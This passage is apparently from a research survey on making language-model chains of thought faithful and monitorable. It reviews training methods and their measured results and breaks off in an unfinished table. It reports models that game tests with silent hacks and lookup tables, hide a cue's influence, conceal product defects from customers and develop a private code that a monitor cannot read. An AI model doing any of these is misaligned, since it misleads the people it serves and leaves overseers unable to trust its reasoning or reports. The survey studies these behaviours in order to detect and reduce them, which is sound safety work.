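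Hase and Potts compared the two methods on MMLU with gpt-oss-120b. Their own method, Counterfactual Simulation Training, raised the G-mean by 27 points. Verbalization finetuning raised it by 5, with fewer real cases caught and more false alarms than under their method. One likely reason is that Counterfactual Simulation Training checks each rewritten chain against the model's behaviour and repeats the process as the model changes. But they tested verbalization finetuning without the reinforcement learning it was meant to prepare for, during which acknowledgements had risen from 43% to 94%, so the comparison doesn't show which method would leave fewer silent hacks after such training.

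### Rewarding explanations written after the answer

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, compute the reward without a simulator. They insert a word or a hint into a question and check whether the model's answer changes. The model then explains its answer, and gets a reward of 1 if the explanation mentions an insertion that changed the answer or omits one that didn't. In their example, "Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report" becomes "Jordan secretly stayed late". If the model's answer about Jordan's motive changes from being helpful to taking credit, the explanation should mention the secrecy.

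They measure success by phi-CCT, the correlation between whether an insertion mattered and whether the explanation mentions it. If half of the insertions matter, and a model mentions 80% of those and 20% of the rest, the correlation is 0.6. A model that mentions everything, or nothing, scores zero. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025), which introduced the measure, proves that no strategy has an expected score above zero without information about which words matter.

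When the insertions were single words, reinforcement learning raised the correlation from near zero to 0.54 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and to 0.40 for a Qwen model of the same size. For hints such as a teacher's opinion, the figures were 0.66 and 0.61. The paper gives the same two figures for a different experiment with hints, so one pair may be an error. Training on inserted words carried over weakly to hints in the Llama model, with a correlation of 0.18, but not in the Qwen model.

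In the other experiment, the researchers trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether an inserted word had changed their answer. The models became fairly good at this, but when asked to explain an answer, they still often wrote that the word had no effect. Evidently, a model can have information about what influenced its answer but omit it from its explanations unless training rewards including it.

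These results have two weaknesses. Before training, Cheah and colleagues determined which insertions mattered, but they didn't check again during training, so the model's decisions may have moved towards the old labels. The method also trains explanations that the model writes after answering, so the answer can't depend on them.

### A true account or an accurate forecast?

Reasoning can let others predict a model's behaviour without describing how the model reached its answer. Suppose the model that chose New York as the northernmost city writes its usual argument about snow and adds, "Without the professor's guess, I would have said Rome." The simulator will correctly predict Rome when the guess is removed from the question, although the argument about snow is still false. The reward depends only on the part of the text that helps predict the answer to the changed question.

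Hase and Potts's results show that their reward can produce forecasts of this kind. In one experiment, they put the cue only in the changed question, not in the one the model was explaining. The model learned to describe how it would respond to a cue it had not seen, and had to guess which cue to discuss. Such a description can't be part of how the model reached its answer.

The chains in the main experiment also contain something like a forecast of what the model would have answered without the cue. One question concerned a man who set fire to waste paper in a restaurant so that he could leave without paying, and the cue was the opinion of the Stanford professor Robert Sapolsky. Before training, Qwen3-235B argued at length for Sapolsky's option. After training, it argued for the other option, then said it would defer to Sapolsky and switched to his. The legal argument now serves as the forecast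 and no longer supports the final answer.

There is still a good case for calling this more faithful. "I would have answered differently without the professor" is a claim about what caused the answer, and the researchers checked such claims by removing the cue. The low rate of false alarms shows that models didn't simply learn to report an influence whenever they saw a cue. Their success with new cues suggests that they learned something more general than six specific reports. A monitor looking for improper influences mostly needs accurate forecasts about the relevant influence.

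But that knowledge may be narrow. Training on cues didn't improve predictions for general changes to a question, and training on general changes didn't improve predictions for cues, so developers might need examples of every kind of influence they want models to report. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested trained explanations of unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts, using five simulators of different strengths. The explanations helped the weak simulators but made the strong ones worse, because the models made confident, specific and often wrong claims about what would change their behaviour. A gain with one simulator may therefore disappear or become a loss with a stronger one.

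An accurate admission also doesn't show that the answer depends on it. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) makes this point about its own measure of how often models state a decision to follow a cue. Editing the reasoning could help test whether the answer depends on the admission. Researchers could take the trained model's reasoning about the Sun and Mars, replace the sentence in which it decides to follow the comment with a decision to ignore it, and let the model answer. If it now chooses B, the stated decision helped determine the original answer. If it still chooses A, the comment affected the answer directly, and the admission accurately described a choice that the model made outside its written reasoning.

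## Can training make the reasoning carry more information about the answer?

Counterfactual Simulation Training may only teach models to report the kinds of influence that its examples cover. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reward that doesn't depend on choosing those influences in advance. The reward favours reasoning that makes the model's own output easier to predict, and it needs no monitor or labelled examples of misbehaviour. The paper, first published in February, adds this reward to ordinary reinforcement learning. *Monitorability Is Trainable*, published by Anwar and colleagues in October, uses the reward alone in a separate training stage, which can also repair damaged models.

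### What a monitor needs from the reasoning

A neural network learns to turn its input into internal representations that help it do its task. Anwar and colleagues treat a chain of thought as another learned representation, made of words. Training shapes it to help the model produce a rewarded output, but a monitor uses it for a different task, such as predicting whether that output is a cheat. Monitoring therefore depends on transfer, which is how well a representation learned for one task serves another. The reward depends only on the first task, so it is unsurprising that monitoring works well in some settings and badly in others.

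Developers could train for a particular monitoring task, but chains of thought are appealing to read partly because they may reveal problems nobody expected. Research on transfer suggests preparing for unknown tasks by preserving as much information as possible about the thing of interest. For most monitors, that is the model's output.

The researchers distinguish three levels at which monitoring can fail:

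- **Missing information.** The reasoning omits what a monitor would need to predict the behaviour.
- **Illegible text.** The information is there, but people and other models can't easily understand it.
- **Monitor error.** The reasoning states the information clearly, and the monitor still gets it wrong.

Their reward addresses only missing information. They start there because even a perfect monitor can't use information the text doesn't contain. An early version of the work, *Information-Theoretic Conditions for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability and Methods for Improving It*, likewise gives two conditions for successful monitoring: the reasoning must contain the information, and the monitor must be able to extract it.

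### From mutual information to a reward

The reward is based on I(O;Z|X), the mutual information between the reasoning (Z) and the output (O) for a given prompt (X). It is the average of log p(o|x,z) − log p(o|x), the difference between the output's log probability when the reasoning is known and when it is unknown.

The second probability is an average over all the reasoning the model might write, which is too much to compute. The researchers therefore sample several responses to each prompt, often 8 or 16, and average over those. Response i then earns:

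reward = log p(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log [(1/n) × Σ p(oᵢ | x, zₖ)], summed over k = 1 to n

Suppose a model answers the question about the northernmost city twice. The first chain argues for Rome and the second for New York, and each ends with the answer it argues for. The model gives "Rome" a probability of 0.9 after the first chain and 0.1 after the second, an average of 0.5. The reward is log 0.9 − log 0.5, or about 0.59 nats (a nat, the unit for natural logarithms, is about 1.44 bits). The reward would be zero if "Rome" were equally likely after both chains.

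Swapping in other chains works like the editing tests described earlier, so an answer that ignores the reasoning earns no reward. Placeholder text that would fit any output equally well also earns none. The researchers divide the reward by the output's length so that the model doesn't gain by writing longer outputs.

### What the reward can miss

Anwar and colleagues prove that monitoring for a property Y of the output, such as whether a program is a hack, requires some mutual information between Y and the reasoning Z, given the prompt X. An ideal monitor that reads the prompt and the reasoning can be more accurate than one that sees only the prompt by at most √(2 × I(Y;Z|X)). If the reasoning adds 0.02 nats of information about the property, the gain can't exceed 20 percentage points.

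But mutual information with the output isn't sufficient, because it has two parts:

I(O;Z|X) = I(Y;Z|X) + I(O;Z|X,Y)

The reward increases the total information the reasoning carries about the answer, not specifically the part that helps a monitor detect hacks. A model could in principle get a higher reward by announcing which variable names its program will use, without revealing that the program is a hack. The researchers show that monitoring can't get worse if training adds information to the reasoning without removing any, but the reward doesn't ensure this.

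The reward also does little to expose cues. An argument about snow that ends with New York predicts the answer "New York" very well, so it earns the same reward whether or not a professor's guess prompted it. If the model follows the professor every time, "New York" is equally likely after every chain, and the reward is zero whatever the reasoning contains. The analysis assumes that the monitor is looking for a property of the output. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that it may not apply to monitoring the process behind the output, which includes the professor's influence.

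### Adding the reward to ordinary training

The February experiments mainly used 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, on three tasks with loopholes. In a programming task, the model had to pass two visible tests, and a third was hidden. In a mathematics task, the checker accepted any negative number as correct. The third task was to translate theorems into Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs. The checker for this task tested only whether the result compiled, so an empty statement could pass.

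With only the task reward, the models learned to exploit the loopholes. In the mathematics and Lean tasks, their reasoning also became a poor guide to their outputs, although nothing graded the reasoning. Adding a penalty from a monitor made the reasoning a worse guide in all three tasks. When the researchers added the mutual-information reward to the task reward and the penalty, the model unlearned the hack in the programming task and never learned it in mathematics. In Lean it still hacked, but less often.

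Anwar, Bakker and colleagues give an example in another version of the paper. Two snowballs are melting, one twice as wide as the other, and the model must work out how much of the smaller one remains when half of the larger one has melted. The right answer is one fifth. Without the mutual-information reward, the model concluded in its reasoning that the answer was one half but then answered −50, which the checker accepted. With the reward, it reached the same conclusion and answered one half, which was still wrong but followed from its reasoning.

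A judge model also graded how completely the final models' reasoning covered the steps to their answers, on the scale from 0 to 4 that Emmons and colleagues introduced:

| Reward | Programming | Mathematics | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Task and monitor | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Task, monitor and mutual information | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

Legibility was above 3.9 in every case, so a reader could have easily followed the uninformative reasoning without noticing that anything was missing. The coverage score isn't fully reliable either. The model that had learned to fool the monitor already scored 3.27 in mathematics, presumably because its derivations looked complete even though its answers didn't follow from them.

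The weight of the new reward also matters. In several of the models, too much weight reduced the share of correct programs.

### Making a private code costly

The reward depends on how well the model's reasoning predicts its output according to the model itself, so the model can also earn it with reasoning that only it understands. The researchers tested this by rewarding a 3-billion-parameter model for solving equations while convincing a monitor that it would fail. In one of the five runs with the mutual-information reward, the model developed a private code that the monitor couldn't read. That run had by far the highest estimated mutual information, but the model could no longer solve the equations.

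The October method therefore adds a penalty for changing what a given chain leads to. It compares the probability of each output after a chain with its probability after the same chain in the starting model, using the chi-squared divergence:

χ² = Σ (new probability − old probability)² / old probability

If a chain used to lead to answers A and B equally often and now leads to A 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.64. If it used to lead to A 90% of the time and now leads to B 90% of the time, the divergence is 7.1. The researchers set a budget of between 0.4 and 1 in their main experiments, and the penalty's weight increases whenever the model exceeds it. Training can therefore make an ambiguous chain more decisive within the budget, but reversing a chain's meaning produces a much larger divergence.

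A simpler safeguard would keep the overall frequency of each output the same, but a model could then swap the meanings of two chains without penalty, as long as the totals didn't change. The chosen penalty still wouldn't apply to a code that the starting model already understands. Anwar and colleagues claim only that it discourages new codes.

They also changed the reward to focus on the least informative chains, because a high average can hide a few uninformative ones. For each prompt, they cap the reward at the 75th percentile, so the most informative quarter of the chains gain nothing from becoming more informative. In the shortening experiment described below, training with the capped reward produced better scores than training with the uncapped one in every comparison, both on average and for the worst of four chains per question.

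### Revelation and replacement

The penalty doesn't determine which chains the model writes, so a model that hacks silently can become easier to monitor in two ways. In what the researchers call **revelation**, it keeps hacking, but its reasoning now shows the hacking. In **replacement**, it writes different reasoning that leads to different behaviour, such as an honest solution. The reward doesn't favour either, so which one occurs depends on what the starting model can readily do.

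Both occurred on a task to convert degrees to radians. The damaged model's program worked only for 60 and 90 degrees, the two angles in the visible tests, and nothing in its reasoning indicated this. After one training run, the program still worked only for those angles, but the model stated this limit in its reasoning. After another run, the model's program also passed the hidden test.

### Reasoning lost to shortening

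Long chains of thought use a lot of compute, so developers often train models to write shorter ones. This can remove steps that a monitor needs, even if training does not reward hiding them. In one experiment, researchers trained gpt-oss-120b on science questions with a reward for correct answers and a penalty for long responses. The penalty applied only when every sampled answer to a question was correct. On GPQA-Diamond, the median chain shrank from 881 tokens to 261. The monitorability score, defined here as the geometric mean of legibility and coverage, fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4.

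Training with the mutual-information reward then raised the score to 3.66 and the median length to 384 tokens. The model had regained 56.3% of the lost monitorability and kept 80.2% of the token savings. The recovery was weaker on questions unlike those used in training:

| Test | Lost monitorability regained | Token savings kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 42.4% | 82.2% |
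| AIME (competition mathematics) | 23.6% | 72.5% |

One AIME problem required counting the values of x strictly between 0 and 2π for which sin 5x is zero. The shortened reasoning used a general rule and got ten. The repaired reasoning listed the values and got nine, because 0 and 2π don't count, which corrected the final answer. Across the AIME problems, shortening the reasoning lowered accuracy from 78% to 59%, and repairing it raised accuracy to 64%.

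These percentages describe small changes, since shortening had lowered the model's GPQA-Diamond score by only 0.31 points. A reward for longer reasoning also did about as well as the mutual-information reward here, though not in the experiments that follow. Recovering more of the lost performance can mean giving up much of the savings. In a model with half as much shortening training, loosening the budget from 0.5 to 1 raised the share of the loss recovered from 58.9% to 74.6%, but reduced the share of the savings kept from 76.8% to 37.5%.

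This kind of training would be risky if it also made models better at controlling what their reasoning reveals. The researchers tested this by instructing the shortened model to follow various constraints in its chain of thought. It complied 9.1% of the time before the repair and 8.2% or 9.3% afterwards, depending on the budget.

### Repairing reasoning that had learned to hide

The programming model described earlier, which had learned to avoid a monitor's alarms, was a harder case. The researchers trained it with only the mutual-information reward, the penalty and a small reward for keeping to the required format. It received no reward for passing tests and no feedback from the monitor. The table shows average results over five runs with the penalty and three without it, and the G-means are calculated from those averages.

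| | Damaged model | After repair | After training without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacks | 86.3% | 26.6% | 10.7% |
| Correct programs | 11.2% | 48.6% | 20.7% |
| Other failures | 2.5% | 24.8% | 68.6% |
| Hacks the monitor caught (recall) | 1.4% | 37.4% | 54.5% |
| False alarms | 2.9% | 3.9% | 20.1% |
| G-mean | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.66 |

Training without the penalty gave a slightly higher G-mean, but most of the resulting programs were neither hacks nor correct. Only 23% of the monitor's alarms concerned real hacks, compared with 77% after the full repair, and a monitor whose alarms are usually false is of little use to the people who have to investigate them.

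Replacement accounts for most of the improvement. Silent hacks fell from about 85 in every 100 attempts to 17. Hacks that the monitor caught rose only from 1 to 10, while correct programs rose from 11 to 49. To find the source of the correct programs, the researchers let each model continue from the other's reasoning. The damaged model solved 12.0% of the tasks after its own reasoning but 47.6% after the repaired model's reasoning. The repaired model solved 48.2% after that same reasoning. The damaged model could evidently still write correct code, and the training mainly taught it to write reasoning that led to it.

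The reasoning also revealed somewhat more about the hacks. When the researchers counted only the kind of hack that the damaged model had favoured, the monitor's recall still rose from 1.4% to 42.4%, but the monitor missed most of the remaining hacks.

The repair worked better on the customer-support model that had learned from invented documents to conceal product defects. In conversations about a real defect, denials fell from 55.6% to 24.5% and open admissions rose from 17.3% to 74.6%. The monitor caught 93.1% of the remaining denials, up from 39.5% before the repair. The share of these conversations with a denial that the monitor missed fell from about 34% to about 2%.

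These figures average two runs with very different final denial rates, roughly 13% and 36%. Both were well above the original model's 0.7%. Without the penalty, denials disappeared. The penalty keeps the model close to its starting version, which in this experiment was the dishonest one, so it can preserve bad behaviour as well as useful skills.

### Predicting unsafe answers

The researchers also applied this training to a model that nobody had deliberately damaged, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, using three collections of harmful requests. A monitor read the reasoning up to various points and predicted whether the answer would be safe. Balanced accuracy averages the monitor's accuracy on safe and unsafe answers, so guessing would score 50%.

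| Collection | Balanced accuracy before | Balanced accuracy after | Unsafe answers before | Unsafe answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 63.8% | 74.6% | 25.7% | 19.0% |
| StrongREJECT | 68.1% | 73.4% | 31.1% | 22.4% |
| SORRY-Bench | 64.5% | 69.8% | 21.9% | 22.8% |

Predictions from the model's internal activity also improved, by 3 to 9 percentage points. On SORRY-Bench, the monitor did better although the model was no safer.

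On HarmBench, the reasoning became a better guide to the answer mostly because it contained fewer plans that the model didn't carry out, which reduced the monitor's false alarms. Before training, the model often seemed to plan to help with a harmful request and then gave a safe answer. Such a plan appeared in 68.8% of the partial chains that preceded safe answers before training, and in 23.6% afterwards. For example, when someone asked for advice on secretly recording conversations, nearly all of the model's answers were safe both before and after training. The monitor's prediction was correct for 7 of 35 partial chains before training and for 30 of 34 afterwards.

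### How much of the reasoning affects the answer?

The researchers used Causal Importance of Reasoning, Yu and colleagues' measure that cuts a chain short at many points, to test whether answers had come to depend more on the reasoning. The measure rose from 0.022 to 0.135 nats in the programming model and from 0.034 to 0.094 in the customer-support model. It didn't improve on the three collections of harmful requests, so the researchers didn't show that the clearer reasoning there had more influence on whether the model complied.

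Another test, adapted from Du and colleagues, identifies which passages affect the answer. The researchers stopped a chain after every eighth sentence and had the model complete it many times from each stopping point. They counted a passage as consequential if adding it very probably changed the chance of the eventual answer by more than 10 percentage points.

In the shortened version of gpt-oss-120b, the share of chains with at least one consequential passage rose from 37.4% to 41.9% on GPQA-Diamond, and the share of passages that were consequential rose from 26.4% to 30.7%. In a smaller model that judged everyday ethical disputes, the share of chains with at least one consequential passage rose from 15% to 18%, or from 24% to 32% when the prompt contained a cue. But the smaller model's chains became about twice as long, and the share of passages that were consequential fell.

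The evidence for these gains is weak because the uncertainty range before training overlaps the one after. In both models, most chains still contained no passage that measurably changed the answer.

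## Can a model be made to depend on the reasoning it writes?

Rewarding informative reasoning doesn't stop a model from answering directly from the prompt. Other training methods try to prevent this, for example by hiding the question while the model answers, or by penalising an answer that stays the same after someone corrupts a reasoning step. These methods make answers depend more on the reasoning, usually with little loss of accuracy. But a model can depend on its reasoning without using the words as a human reader would, and sometimes it should ignore a step that is wrong.

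### Answering without the question

Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, gave language models reasoning that belonged to a different question. For example, they asked whether Poseidon is similar to Vulcan but supplied reasoning about Neptune, the Roman god of the sea. GPT-4 changed its answers only 30% of the time when given this kind of altered reasoning.

Their remedy, FRODO, uses two small models. One learns to write reasoning and to prefer correct chains to incorrect ones. The other reads the question and the reasoning, then answers. It trains on correct reasoning paired with the right answer and on altered reasoning paired with the wrong answer that follows from it. To measure dependence, the researchers recorded how far accuracy fell when they replaced the original reasoning with altered reasoning. On one set of questions, it fell 32.2 points with ordinary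 finetuning and 39.9 with FRODO. On another, it fell 29.2 and 31.2 points, respectively. FRODO also improved accuracy with the correct reasoning.

FRODO's second model can still see the question. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, take the question away. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model reads it and writes a chain of 50 to 150 tokens, depending on the task. The same model must then predict the answer from the chain alone. ("Markovian" describes a process whose next state depends only on the present one, which here is the chain.) The reward compares the model with a frozen copy of its starting version, which writes its own reasoning:

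reward = log p(correct answer | reasoning) − log p₀(correct answer | starting model's reasoning)

If the trained model gives the correct answer 80% probability and the starting model gives it 20%, the reward is log 4, or about 1.39 nats. A penalty also keeps the wording close to what the starting model would write.

| Task | Accuracy before training | Trained to answer from the reasoning alone | Trained with the question in view |
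|---|---|---|---|
| Adding fifteen numbers | 1.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 36.1% | 79.9% | 78.6% |
| SVAMP (short word problems) | 18.0% | 42.3% | 43.3% |
| GSM8K (longer word problems) | 19.6% | 57.1% | 63.3% |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 21.4% | 55.5% | 68.7% |

Hiding the question made almost no difference on three of the tasks, but lowered scores by 6 points on GSM8K and 13 on MMLU. Before training, the model listed the numbers to be added and wrote down a wrong total. After training, it kept a running sum, which a reader can check line by line.

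Viteri and colleagues then damaged the chains. On ARC-Challenge, accuracy fell 25 percentage points more for the model that could not see the question than for the model that could. On GSM8K the difference was 5 points. The comparison almost guarantees such a gap, since one model can still use the question when the reasoning is unusable and the other can't. The gap also came mainly from deleted or garbled text. Replacing digits, which most resembles an ordinary calculation mistake, lowered both models' accuracy about equally.

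The trained chains also helped other models predict the answers, including GPT-2, which is much smaller and should be unable to decipher a sophisticated private code. This is good evidence that the chains are in ordinary language, but weaker evidence that the reasoning steps made the answers easier to predict, because a chain that ends by stating the answer would help any model.

Closing the direct path from prompt to answer doesn't reveal what shaped the reasoning, either. In the example of the northernmost city, the professor's guess could still lead the model to write the argument about snow without mentioning the guess. Viteri and colleagues therefore claim only that the written reasoning is sufficient for the answer, not that it mirrors the model's internal computation.

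### Breaking one step

Another way to make a model depend on its reasoning is to corrupt that reasoning during training and penalise the model if its answer does not change. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2025) developed such a method in *Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity*. The revised paper is titled *Causal Consistency Regularization*, which is the method's current name.

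In one example, Jessie has 20 dollars and buys four packs of crayons at 2 dollars each. The model writes that Jessie spent 4 × 2 = 8 dollars and has 20 − 8 = 12 dollars left. A small editor model then changes the minus sign to a plus, making the last step 20 + 8 = 12, and a checking program confirms that the reasoning is no longer valid. The model must then answer from the question and the broken chain. An ordinarily finetuned model still answers 12, but after the new training the model answers 28.

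The loss subtracts a bonus for changing the answer from the usual loss for getting it wrong:

L = −log p(correct answer | question, chain) − λ × KL

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's answer probabilities after the original chain and after the broken one. Suppose 12 and 28 are the only possible answers, and the model gives 12 a probability of 90% after the original chain, which makes the first term 0.11. If the model still gives 12 a probability of 90% after the broken chain, the divergence is zero and the loss stays at 0.11. If that probability drops to 10%, the divergence is 1.76. With λ at 0.5, the value the researchers chose, the loss falls to −0.77, so training strongly favours a model whose answer probabilities change when the chain is broken.

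They measured sensitivity as the share of correctly answered questions on which a broken step changed the answer. These are the results for a 13-billion-parameter Llama model:

| Questions | Sensitivity, ordinary finetuning | Sensitivity, new method | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (GSM8K) | 22.4% | 85.1% | −0.8 points |
| Facts from several documents (HotpotQA) | 25.1% | 84.6% | −0.9 points |
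| Logic (ProofWriter) | 19.8% | 82.3% | −0.7 points |
| Biomedicine (PubMedQA) | 28.7% | 67.3% | −0.7 points |

The efficient version of the method added 8.7% overhead to training. Sensitivity also reached 64% to 77% on kinds of edits left out of training, such as swapping "before" and "after". It rose much less, from 18.3% to 34.9%, when the model had to find and cite its own passages. Even identifying the words an argument depends on is hard in open-ended text, whereas arithmetic has a short list of operators to swap.

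The low scores before training don't prove that the answers were independent of the reasoning. In the crayon example, the broken line still ends in 12. A model that copies the last number in its reasoning depends completely on the text, yet it would answer 12 and count as insensitive. To answer 28, a model has to follow the altered sign instead of the number written beside it. The line contradicts itself, and neither answer is clearly the faithful one.

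### Changing only the update

Jia and colleagues intervene in the step where reinforcement learning uses rewards to update the model's weights, leaving the responses and rewards themselves unchanged. In this step, the training program first runs the model over a finished response to compute the probability of each token (the forward pass). It then works backwards through the same calculation to find how each weight should change, and these adjustments are called gradients. Tokens draw information from earlier tokens through attention, so the direct path from prompt to answer consists largely of answer tokens attending to prompt tokens.

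| Intervention | What it changes in the update | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Update mask | Answer tokens can't attend to the prompt in the forward pass | Needs slower attention software; extra memory grows with the square of the text's length |
| Gradient mask | The forward pass is normal, but no learning signal passes back through attention from answer to prompt | The same |
| Reasoning-only gradients | The forward pass is normal, but only the computation at reasoning tokens directly changes the weights | Some extra computation and memory; works with fast attention software |
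| Adversarial perturbation (FACT) | The program shifts the prompt's internal representation slightly in a harmful direction, then trains the model on the shifted version | An extra pass to find the harmful direction |

Another drawback of the update mask is that the update treats the answer as if the model had not seen the prompt, even though the model saw it when writing the answer. The gradient mask avoids this mismatch. The perturbation instead makes fine details of the prompt unreliable, so the model gains less by using them directly.

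The researchers found both masks infeasible in their mathematics experiment because of the memory required. A prompt and response could take up about 11,000 tokens there, compared with about 2,800 in their code experiments, which makes a full table of attention between all pairs of tokens about 15 times as large.

With either mask, information from the prompt can still reach the answer without appearing in the written reasoning. Reasoning tokens attend to the prompt, and answer tokens attend to the internal activity at those reasoning tokens, which can encode more than the words do. The professor's guess could therefore affect the answer through the internal activity at the word "snow". Viteri and colleagues prevent this by removing the question and having the model read its chain afresh.

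### The shortcut remains but becomes visible

Jia and colleagues first trained a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model on arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model increasingly followed the guess even when it was wrong, while the guessed number seldom appeared in the reasoning. All four interventions made the number appear much more often. Most versions ended with an overall accuracy of about 75%, which a model can reach without doing any arithmetic. Reasoning-only gradients also substantially improved accuracy on problems with a wrong guess, so they partly prevented the shortcut.

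A number in the reasoning might be only a mention. The researchers therefore altered the guess, either in the prompt or where the reasoning repeated it, and measured how far each change shifted the probabilities of the answers:

score = (shift from reasoning − shift from prompt) / (shift from reasoning + shift from prompt)

Shifts of 0.3 and 0.1 would give a score of 0.5, meaning the copy in the reasoning matters more. Ordinary training pushed the score further and further below zero. The two masks and reasoning-only gradients kept it near or above zero, while the perturbation helped less consistently. This is better evidence than the mentions alone because it shows that the answer used the copy of the number in the reasoning.

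In the second experiment, Gemma models with 4 and 12 billion parameters had to repair faulty programs and were rewarded for passing tests they could see. All versions soon passed nearly all of the visible tests, but the 4-billion-parameter models passed only about 32% of the hidden ones. Many of their programs were lookup tables, which list the right output for each visible test. After ordinary training, the reasoning almost never revealed this, and the gradient mask did not help. With the other three interventions, the reasoning revealed it much more often. Reasoning-only gradients were the most reliable, and with them a judge model found the shortcut in nearly all the chains that led to a hack. The larger model showed the same pattern.

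The disclosures showed the workaround but did not describe it as one. In one example, the program had to check whether a small pattern occurs inside a larger grid. After training with the perturbation, the model's reasoning described real bugs, introduced "a corrected version" and then wrote out a lookup table. A monitor that can read code would catch the lookup table, but a person who read only the sentences would still think the model had repaired the program.

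The third experiment is the most informative about generalisation because the training contained no hints. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, with either ordinary updates or reasoning-only gradients, and added wrong hints only when they tested it on 1,000 problems. The two versions were equally accurate without hints and followed the wrong hints about equally often. But the ordinary version's responses became less transparent about following hints as training went on, while about 90% of the reasoning-only version's hint-following responses reflected the hint at least implicitly in their reasoning.

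One possible explanation is that, with reasoning-only gradients, the weights can't learn directly from the computation at the answer tokens, so whatever earns the reward has to develop while the model is still writing its reasoning. A shortcut such as a lookup table is then likely to appear in the written reasoning, where a monitor can detect it more easily. This wouldn't make the model less likely to cheat, and in the code experiment it did not, but there was also no measured loss in task performance.

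### Giving credit to the steps that helped

The methods so far force the model to depend on its reasoning. *Deliberative Credit Assignment*, a proposal from a researcher at the company AE Studio, aims instead to make faithful reasoning useful to the model as a way to learn faster. It starts from a known weakness of outcome-based reinforcement learning. As *InT* explains, a correct answer reinforces every step equally, including useless ones, and a wrong answer discourages good steps along with bad ones.

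*Deliberative Credit Assignment* proposes having one or more reviewer models read each chain, without seeing the original model's internal activity, and work out which steps led to the solution. Training would then reward only the tokens in those steps, or use an edited chain that leaves out the dead ends. The model would learn more slowly if its reasoning were unfaithful, because the reviewers would credit the wrong steps. Training should therefore reinforce faithful reasoning, and developers would have a commercial reason to adopt the method. The proposal is still theoretical, with experiments planned.

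Models might learn to impress the reviewers. According to the proposal, this wouldn't change the total reward, because that depends only on whether the answer is right, and the reviewers only decide how to divide it. But in the simplest version the proposal describes, every token in a useful step earns a reward and every other token earns nothing. A chain with more steps that look useful would then earn more in total, unless the program scales the shares to a fixed sum.

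Even when the total credit is fixed, how it is divided determines which habits training strengthens. Suppose the professor correctly guesses Rome, and the model copies the guess but writes a sound argument from latitude. A reviewer will credit that argument, although it played no part in the answer. Because reviewers can judge only how useful a step seems, the method may reward plausibility over faithfulness when the two differ. Slower learning would eventually penalise such chains only if the false credit made later answers worse, which it probably wouldn't when the argument is sound.

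### What the text means to the model

All these methods aim to make the answer depend on the written reasoning, but none guarantees that it depends on what the reasoning means. For example, a model could write "let me be careful" before every answer of A and "let me be thorough" before every answer of B, and swapping the phrases could swap the answers. The answer would then depend entirely on the reasoning, and someone who knew the pattern could predict it perfectly, but an ordinary reader would learn nothing from the text.

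A stricter test would check that the answer changes to the one the edited reasoning supports. If someone changes 20 − 8 = 12 to 20 + 8 = 28 in the crayon problem, a model that reads the line as people do and relies on it should answer 28. An answer of 7 would show that the edit had an effect, but not that the model had used the sum. The loss that Akter and colleagues use rewards any large shift away from the original answer, and their measure of sensitivity counts any change, so neither separates these two cases. FRODO comes closer to the stricter test because it trains the model to give the specific wrong answer that the altered reasoning supports.

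### When a model should ignore its reasoning

The more a model depends on its written reasoning, the more vulnerable it is to mistakes in that reasoning. *When does Chain-of-Thought Help* (2026) notes that noisy or unfaithful steps can mislead a model so badly that it does worse than it would by answering directly. A model that can still refer to the question may recover from a bad step, but training it to follow every step prevents this.

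Paul and colleagues found that this also affects the measurement of dependence. On school mathematics problems, altering the reasoning lowered ChatGPT's accuracy by 56 points but GPT-4's by only 21, although GPT-4 was better at the task. In its responses, GPT-4 often treated the altered steps as errors and continued with correct ones. This made it less faithful by their measure, even though a careful student would also correct the errors.

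The plus sign in the crayon problem is a slip of this kind. Jessie is spending money, so 12 is the right answer, and Akter and colleagues train the model to give up that answer. Suppose a model makes a slip in 10 of every 100 chains and would normally recover from 6 of them. If it learns to follow every slip, it loses 6 correct answers. The drop of less than one point in their experiments suggests that the actual loss was much smaller, at least on questions where the model's reasoning was usually sound. The loss could be larger on long tasks, where a chain has more steps where it can slip.

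A model can correct a slip without becoming unfaithful if it does so in writing. If it reads "20 + 8 = 12" and silently answers 12, a reader can't tell whether the model noticed the wrong sign, copied the last number or never used the line. If it adds "that should be a minus sign, so 12", the text again explains the answer. The crayon test doesn't allow written corrections, because the model has to answer immediately after the broken chain. Lanham and colleagues' older test with planted mistakes does, because the model continues its reasoning after the mistake. Training based on that test could penalise silent recoveries but not written ones.

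## Can reasoning stay readable while it does real work?

Making a model depend on its reasoning, or correct its mistakes in writing, helps people only if they can read the reasoning. Outcome-based training doesn't keep the text readable, and some models have drifted into mixed languages, shorthand and odd uses of words. Developers can train the model to reason in more ordinary prose, but this usually makes it somewhat less accurate. They can also leave the reasoning alone and train the model to write a second text for readers, but then someone must check that the second text is faithful to the first.

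### How reasoning drifts

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever wording tends to come before a right answer. If chains that mix two languages lead to right answers slightly more often, they become more common, even though nobody intended this. Length penalties also favour shorthand.

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, compared Alibaba's models from successive stages of training. They used a Chinese version of MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems:

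| Model | Most recent kind of training | Problems on which it mixed languages |
|---|---|---|
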